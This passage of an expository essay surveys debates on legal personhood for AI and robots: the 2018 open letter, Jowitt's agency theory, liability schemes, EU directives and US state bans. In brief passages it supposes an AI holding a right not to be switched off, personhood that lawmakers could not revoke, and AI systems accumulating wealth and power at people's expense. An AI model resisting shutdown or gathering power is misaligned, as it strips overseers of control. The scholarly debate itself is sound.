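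Their argument about the technology of the time was stronger. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning said people could still trace the human involvement in what a robot did. Eight years later this is less certain. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), describes AI agents that make transactions and publish without a human approving each step, sometimes with no identifiable human responsible. But Rajagopalan thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with them.

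The signatories also rejected three existing models for a robot's legal status. They thought a robot modelled on a natural person would acquire human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. They ruled out the company model because, unlike a robot, a company has humans who represent and direct it. They considered a trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, too complicated. It would also still need a human trustee and leave the question of liability unsolved.

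The objections to companies and trusts both rest on the fact that these arrangements depend on a human. Rajagopalan's history supports this, showing that corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers have all acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. But a legislature could also appoint a human officeholder for a robot. The signatories' objection is good against a robot person with no human representative, but much weaker against one with a human manager whom the law holds responsible.

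### Does the human-rights argument assume its conclusion?

The signatories say that giving a robot human rights would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, but they do not explain how. If they mean that these documents are about humans, this shows only that robots currently have no claim under them. A new law could give robots rights without taking any away from humans, and European human-rights law already protects the property of companies.

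If the signatories mean instead that only a human can deserve such rights, they assume what they need to prove. Jowitt did not direct his charge of circularity at the letter, but it fits this reading better than it fits the 2017 article. One signatory, writing in RENFORCE Blog, presumed that the letter relied partly on the difficulty of sharing the history and philosophy behind human rights with robots. Jowitt would reply that Gewirth's argument is part of that philosophy and covers every agent.

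The same signatory also suggested a non-circular reading, that rights for robots might restrict the rights of people. If a robot had a right not to be switched off, for example, its owner would lose some control over her property and might be less safe. This is a reason to choose a robot's rights carefully, but it supports refusing all rights only if every possible right would seriously harm people. The signatories also treat the natural-person model as all or nothing, although Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had explained the year before that lawmakers can grant rights one at a time.

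### Pagallo's criticism

Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, criticised the letter in *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), but he also called personhood for the robots of the time nonsense. He thinks both sides confuse being a legal person with being an agent in commercial law, that is, one that can create rights and obligations by making deals, often for someone else. (Jowitt uses "agent" differently.) The European Union acted as an agent in this sense for almost two decades before it had legal personality. A legislature could therefore let a robot make binding contracts without making it a person.

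He also thinks the letter's list of models is incomplete, because it leaves out registers, insurance and the Roman *peculium*, a sum of money or property that the head of a household gave to a slave to do business with. Roman slaves were legally things, yet they traded. The *peculium* kept a slave's bad bargain from ruining the master and gave the other party something to claim against. But if a robot's *peculium* is 50,000 euros and the claim stops there, the injured cyclist is still 150,000 short, even if the law avoids calling the robot a "person".

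Pagallo accuses Bryson, Diamantis and Grant of the same confusion. Children and rivers are legal persons although nobody can hold them to account, so he thinks a robot's lack of accountability cannot rule out personhood. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would probably agree, since they discuss the same rivers. They claim that an unaccountable robot person would be dangerous, not impossible. Accountability also matters more for a delivery robot than for a river, because the robot gets into many more accidents and contracts.

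He more usefully suggests treating the danger as an empirical question. Japan has set up special zones for testing robots, including one at Tsukuba in 2011 to study safety rules and taxation. Trials like these could show whether a particular scheme leaves victims unpaid, but not whether a machine is owed anything, which is the part of the dispute that matters most to Jowitt.

### Whether anyone should build such a machine

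Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would prefer that no one ever had to decide what a robot agent is owed. They suggest governments could ban human-like AI, as they might ban human cloning, or restrict it to small-scale, non-commercial work by individuals.

In 2017 Bryson and her co-authors only doubted that robots would ever have moral rights. Bryson (2026) went further in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, writing that it is "impossible to build an artefact that is peer to a human". She did not argue for this in the paper, a short reply to a correspondent who wanted a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. If she is right, Jowitt's conditional claim might never apply to anything, though a machine could perhaps be an agent without being a human's peer.

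She adds that anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would, if given legal responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". This worry would remain even if the machines were agents. A company that could produce a million agents in a week, and shape what they wanted, might outnumber its human opponents in any decision that depends on numbers. Jowitt could say that an agent's rights to freedom and well-being need not include a vote. But he has compared refusing rights to machines with refusing women the vote, so he would need to explain why the comparison doesn't extend to letting machines vote.

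Jowitt's argument doesn't require anyone to build a robot agent, and a machine that is never built has no rights to violate. He could therefore support a ban on building them. If somebody broke the ban, though, advice about what to build would not settle how to treat the machine that already existed. Jowitt would have a court recognise it as a person. Under Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's principles, lawmakers would have to decide whether its moral rights were weighty enough to enforce, and would put human beings first wherever equally weighty rights conflicted.

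## The pragmatic case for AI personhood, and what lawmakers decided

The pragmatic case for AI personhood is concerned with injured people who have nobody to sue, and leaves aside what a machine might be owed. Its supporters would give some AI systems their own money or insurance, and enough legal status to pay claims from it.

### Accidents that are nobody's fault

Members of the European Parliament had worried about accidents that involve neither a defect nor a careless human. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, give two examples, a car crash and a loss in online trading, in which a system faces a situation its training did not prepare it for. The law could make the owner pay regardless of fault, but Novelli and his co-authors think this may be too harsh, especially when the damage is unexpectedly large. Making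 the producer pay regardless of fault might discourage useful inventions.

One solution is to give the machine its own funds. The owner would commit a known sum to it, and the victim would claim against that sum. Mocanu (2022) mentions in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* that the victim would also benefit from facing one defendant instead of a chain of developers, suppliers and operators around the world.

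Some writers who are open to AI personhood doubt that the gap exists. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, point out that employers already pay for harm their employees do, although an employee is far more independent than any machine. They would hold the producer responsible for a machine that learns, because nobody should sell one until it has learned to work safely. They also ask where the robot's money would come from. Either an owner would provide it, or the robot would charge for its work, which would pass the cost on to users. Insurance could spread the cost in the same way, so personhood would mainly add a limit on how much anyone has to pay.

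They seem to be right if the aim is to compensate an injured cyclist in full. Compulsory insurance with a high limit would pay her more than a robot with 50,000 euros could, and it needs no new legal person. The case for personhood is better in commerce. Bertolini and Episcopo suggest that it might suit trading software on capital markets, because a register could then show what each program may do and whom it represents. They therefore disagree with Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who recommend refusing personhood in all cases.

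### How much personhood?

Novelli and colleagues envisage a legal person that could make contracts, own assets and owe damages, but would have no human rights or family relationships. They do not say which AI systems should get this status, and they suggest that lawmakers could approach it gradually through what Italian lawyers call legal subjectivity. An entity has legal subjectivity if it holds or could acquire at least one right or duty. Italian courts, for example, have awarded damages for injury to an unborn child without treating the child as a person. A legislature could likewise give legal effect to a machine's contracts and cap its owner's liability without deciding whether the machine is a person.

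Novelli and his co-authors say the change to full personality might be nearly complete once owners and users risked only what they had put into the machine, except in cases where they had committed fraud. This cap on liability is central to the scheme and is also what Bryson, Diamantis and Grant fear most, so the size of the sum the law would require matters a great deal. Novelli and his co-authors would tie the status to safety and transparency standards, but they do not name a sum.

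Mocanu would start an AI system with no legal capacities and add each one only if the system's function required it. This approach is modelled on partial legal capacity in German law, which allows a company that is still being formed to act as a legal entity for some purposes. A trading program, for example, might be able to make binding offers and hold the money for its trades. Because it would never have had the full set of rights, nobody would have to explain why it had no right to wages. Mocanu suggests that a public register of each system's functions could help prevent abuse. The proposal offers a method for choosing rights and duties but leaves the actual list to lawmakers.

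*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) offers the most detailed design, which needs no new law. An AI system would run the daily business of an ordinary limited company, which could own assets, make contracts and provide services. A second company, controlled by a human, would own the first and could veto its decisions or shut the system down. The operating company is the legal person, so the AI itself has no rights. Half of the profits would stay in the business, and the other half would pay for research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the recognition of artificial entities. Brensing is preparing a pilot in Cyprus.

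Brensing answers the liability-shield objection by saying the holding company bears ultimate liability. But elsewhere in the paper he relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil, which they seldom do. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. Unless the holding company signs a guarantee and has the money to honour it, the cyclist could still end up 150,000 euros short.

### Chesterman's verdict

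Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He thinks the comparison with companies fails because people make a company's decisions, whereas even the makers of an AI system may not understand what it does. Making a driverless car pay for its own accidents would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Commerce does not need AI to be a legal person either, because American law on electronic transactions already recognizes contracts that software makes for its users. Chesterman would rather require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harm. He would accept companies built around AI systems if any limit on the companies' liability were transparent.

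Chesterman would not grant personhood on grounds of moral worth until a machine demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts. This is a much higher standard than Jowitt's, which even a ruthless machine could meet. Chesterman also thinks the law might expand to include a machine that qualified, while Jowitt thinks it would have to. They may agree about present-day systems, provided that none of them is an agent.

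### A status that lawmakers can take back

Jowitt's theory allows nearly everything the pragmatic authors want. A registered trading program or an AI-run company would be a penumbral person, one that lawmakers may choose whether to create. The disagreement is over withdrawing the status once it stops being useful. Brensing calls the legal agency in his scheme "conditional, monitored, and revocable". If the AI were only a tool, regulators could dissolve the operating company after a breach of its rules without wronging anyone. But if the AI were an agent, Jowitt would deny that lawmakers could withdraw its personhood, however inconvenient it had become.

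*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) makes a similar distinction in existing law. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. It recognises natural persons rather than creating them, since their standing rests on facts about them. Jowitt would class a machine agent with natural persons.

The history of partial legal capacity shows why the difference matters. German jurists defined it in the 1930s as a status for human beings as well as associations, and Mocanu notes that a distorted version of it was used to strip Jews of their rights. A status that lawmakers can adjust does little harm to a company, but it is dangerous for anyone with their own claim to rights. Mocanu answers that lawmakers cannot take away a human being's basic rights, and Jowitt would say the same of every agent.

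Brensing's pragmatic proposal would give legal status to systems that set their own sub-goals, plan over long periods and can justify what they do, because their actions are the hardest to trace to a human. These are also the systems most likely to be agents in Jowitt's sense. On the weaker reading of "choose" and "desire", some of them may already qualify, and a company in which a human can switch them off would give them far less than they were owed. On the stronger reading they may not qualify, and the scheme would be a matter of convenience. A legislature that adopted it would have to keep checking whether the systems qualified as agents.

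### DABUS and a single right

Jowitt comes closest to the pragmatic authors in his Middle Temple article with Colin Birss, who sat on the Court of Appeal panel that heard the DABUS case in 2021. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in patent applications. The court held that under the Patents Act 1977 only a human being can be an inventor. DABUS therefore had no right to a patent, so Thaler could not acquire that right from it. The Supreme Court agreed.

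Jowitt and Birss say a ruling for DABUS could have counted as a very limited grant of legal personhood, covering only the status of inventor. They think the court applied the law correctly, but are open to a new law that treats a future machine as an inventor. Such a machine might hold one specific right that it could pass on, and no other rights or duties. If this made it a legal person in some respect, they write, "then so be it".

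Such an arrangement would mostly benefit whoever ended up with the patent. If the machine were not an agent, its right would be little more than a formality in transferring the patent to the owner. If it were an agent, the owner could hardly take the patent without its consent, and on Jowitt's own theory it would be owed far more than one right. The article's suggestion therefore makes most sense for machines in his discretionary tier.

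### Europe after 2018

In 2020, Jowitt assessed British and European legislative proposals against his agency test. According to Mocanu, Jowitt concluded that it was too early for AI personhood. This fits his theory, under which lawmakers must act only when there is an agent to recognise.

By then the European Commission had declined to take up the idea of electronic persons. Novelli and colleagues report the argument that the EU has no legal power over the question anyway, because each member state decides who counts as a person in its own law. Lawmakers would also have faced the practical problem of how a machine could own things and enter into transactions.

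In October 2020 the European Parliament said there was "no need" to give AI systems legal personality. It proposed that operators of high-risk systems should pay for harm regardless of fault. Operators of other systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but the law would presume they were unless they proved otherwise. Mocanu thinks it is too early to call this a final retreat, since the Parliament's 2017 resolution had referred to electronic persons only "in the long run".

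In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In 2024 the EU adopted a new directive on defective products to replace the one from 1985. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The old one still governs earlier products. Under the new directive, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the victim has shown it to be likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

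These rules weaken the pragmatic case for AI personhood where the harm is a physical injury. A cyclist hit by a robot that had taught itself to cut across cycle lanes could argue that this behaviour made the robot defective, and could sue a manufacturer with the assets to pay damages. The rules help much less with the other example from Novelli and his co-authors, a loss in online trading, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. Claims for those losses still depend on contracts and national law.

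In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor say courts are unlikely to grant AI systems legal personhood unless legislation supports it or the systems have first been accepted through a long period of taking part in social life. They add that the EU's connected rules on data, liability and cybersecurity tend to work against granting it.

### The Law Commission raises the option

In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales discussed legal personality for AI in a paper called *AI and the Law*. The commissioners were not sure that any existing system was advanced enough, but they expected lawmakers to consider this "perhaps radical" option more often if the technology progressed quickly. The paper proposed no reforms.

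Legal Futures reported that the commissioners' reasons in favour of AI personhood included filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. One of their reasons against it was that developers might use AI systems as liability shields. The innovation argument and this objection rest on largely the same effect, because when a developer is protected from a claim, the victim bears the loss unless someone else pays.

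The commissioners also asked how a court would decide whether an AI person had been careless. A court judges a surgeon against a reasonably competent surgeon, but an AI system might be better than any surgeon at reading scans and worse at noticing that a patient is confused. Pragmatic schemes need a way to judge the machine's conduct if it is to be liable for negligence. A fund that paid out regardless of fault would avoid the question, but it would make it less clear why the machine had to be a person.

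### Bans in the United States

Some American states have banned legal personhood for AI, starting with Idaho in 2022. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots. She also worried that campaigners would use personhood to keep people from exploiting natural resources. The ban covers animals and the environment as well as AI. Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. Its sponsor said the law "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", although companies in Utah remain legal persons.

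Alexander and Caviola (2026) count four states with bans by September 2026, adding North Dakota and Tennessee, and similar bills in 12 states since 2022. Liebman reads the North Dakota statute differently. The original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition and passed only a general definition of "person". Liebman quotes the amendment history, so his reading is probably better, which would leave three outright bans.

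Newer bills focus on AI and are more detailed. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare AI systems "non-sentient" and list things they may not do, such as marry, own property or hold corporate office. The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has appealed to the religious doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God.

Alexander and Caviola think today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but they oppose the bans as premature. An AI agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that could take these away might deter the agent even if it felt nothing. This is a direct reply to Bryson's claim that the law cannot deter machines. The argument is still speculative, and Alexander and Caviola say nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change how such a system behaves.

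They also take the case for the bans seriously. Like Bryson, they worry that a company could mass-produce AI voters. They also worry that an AI system with property rights could accumulate wealth and power at people's expense. They would address these dangers with narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting or on marriage between humans and AI. The existing bans may also miss one of their targets, because they do not specify whether a company can be run by something that is not a person. An arrangement like Brensing's might therefore be possible even in a state with a ban.

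### Would a ban bind a court if a machine became an agent?

On Jowitt's theory, a ban on AI personhood is valid against any AI system that is not an agent, because lawmakers may refuse in advance to create penumbral persons. The ban would have no force against a system that is an agent. Declaring that AI is not sentient would not change this, because a legislature cannot decide by vote whether a machine chooses its own ends.

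The two oldest bans, Idaho's and Utah's, differ in a way that matters for Jowitt's argument. Under Idaho's statute, AI "shall not be granted personhood". A follower of Jowitt could argue that a court is not granting personhood when it acknowledges an existing claim to it, though few Idaho judges would be likely to accept this. Utah's statute rules out this argument by forbidding public bodies to grant or "recognize" legal personhood for AI. Jowitt would have to say that the ban on recognition was invalid for an AI that is an agent, and an American court would probably want a constitutional reason before agreeing.

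A ban could also make it harder to find out whether a machine is an agent, because a judge who is barred from recognising it as a person has little reason to hear evidence about whether it makes choices. Narrower bans would conflict less with Jowitt's argument, depending on what they covered. He might accept a law against AI voting, but a law against AI owning money would be harder to defend if an agent had to pay for the electricity it ran on.

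Jowitt and Birss mention Utah's law without criticism, which is a little surprising given Jowitt's theory. They write in the Middle Temple article that the word "person" carries so much everyday meaning that it might be better for legislatures to deal with machine personhood, "as was recently done in Utah". The remark is consistent with the theory if it is only about who should act first, or only about machines that are not agents, but would contradict it if it meant that a legislature could permanently deny personhood to an agent.

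Liebman draws the opposite lesson from the same statute, arguing that supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws relied on misinformation about what campaigners wanted, and that judges should stop passing questions of personhood to legislatures. Jowitt's theory gives judges a reason to keep the final say over agents' personhood, but they would be overruling an elected legislature based on evidence that experts still dispute about whether machines can make choices.
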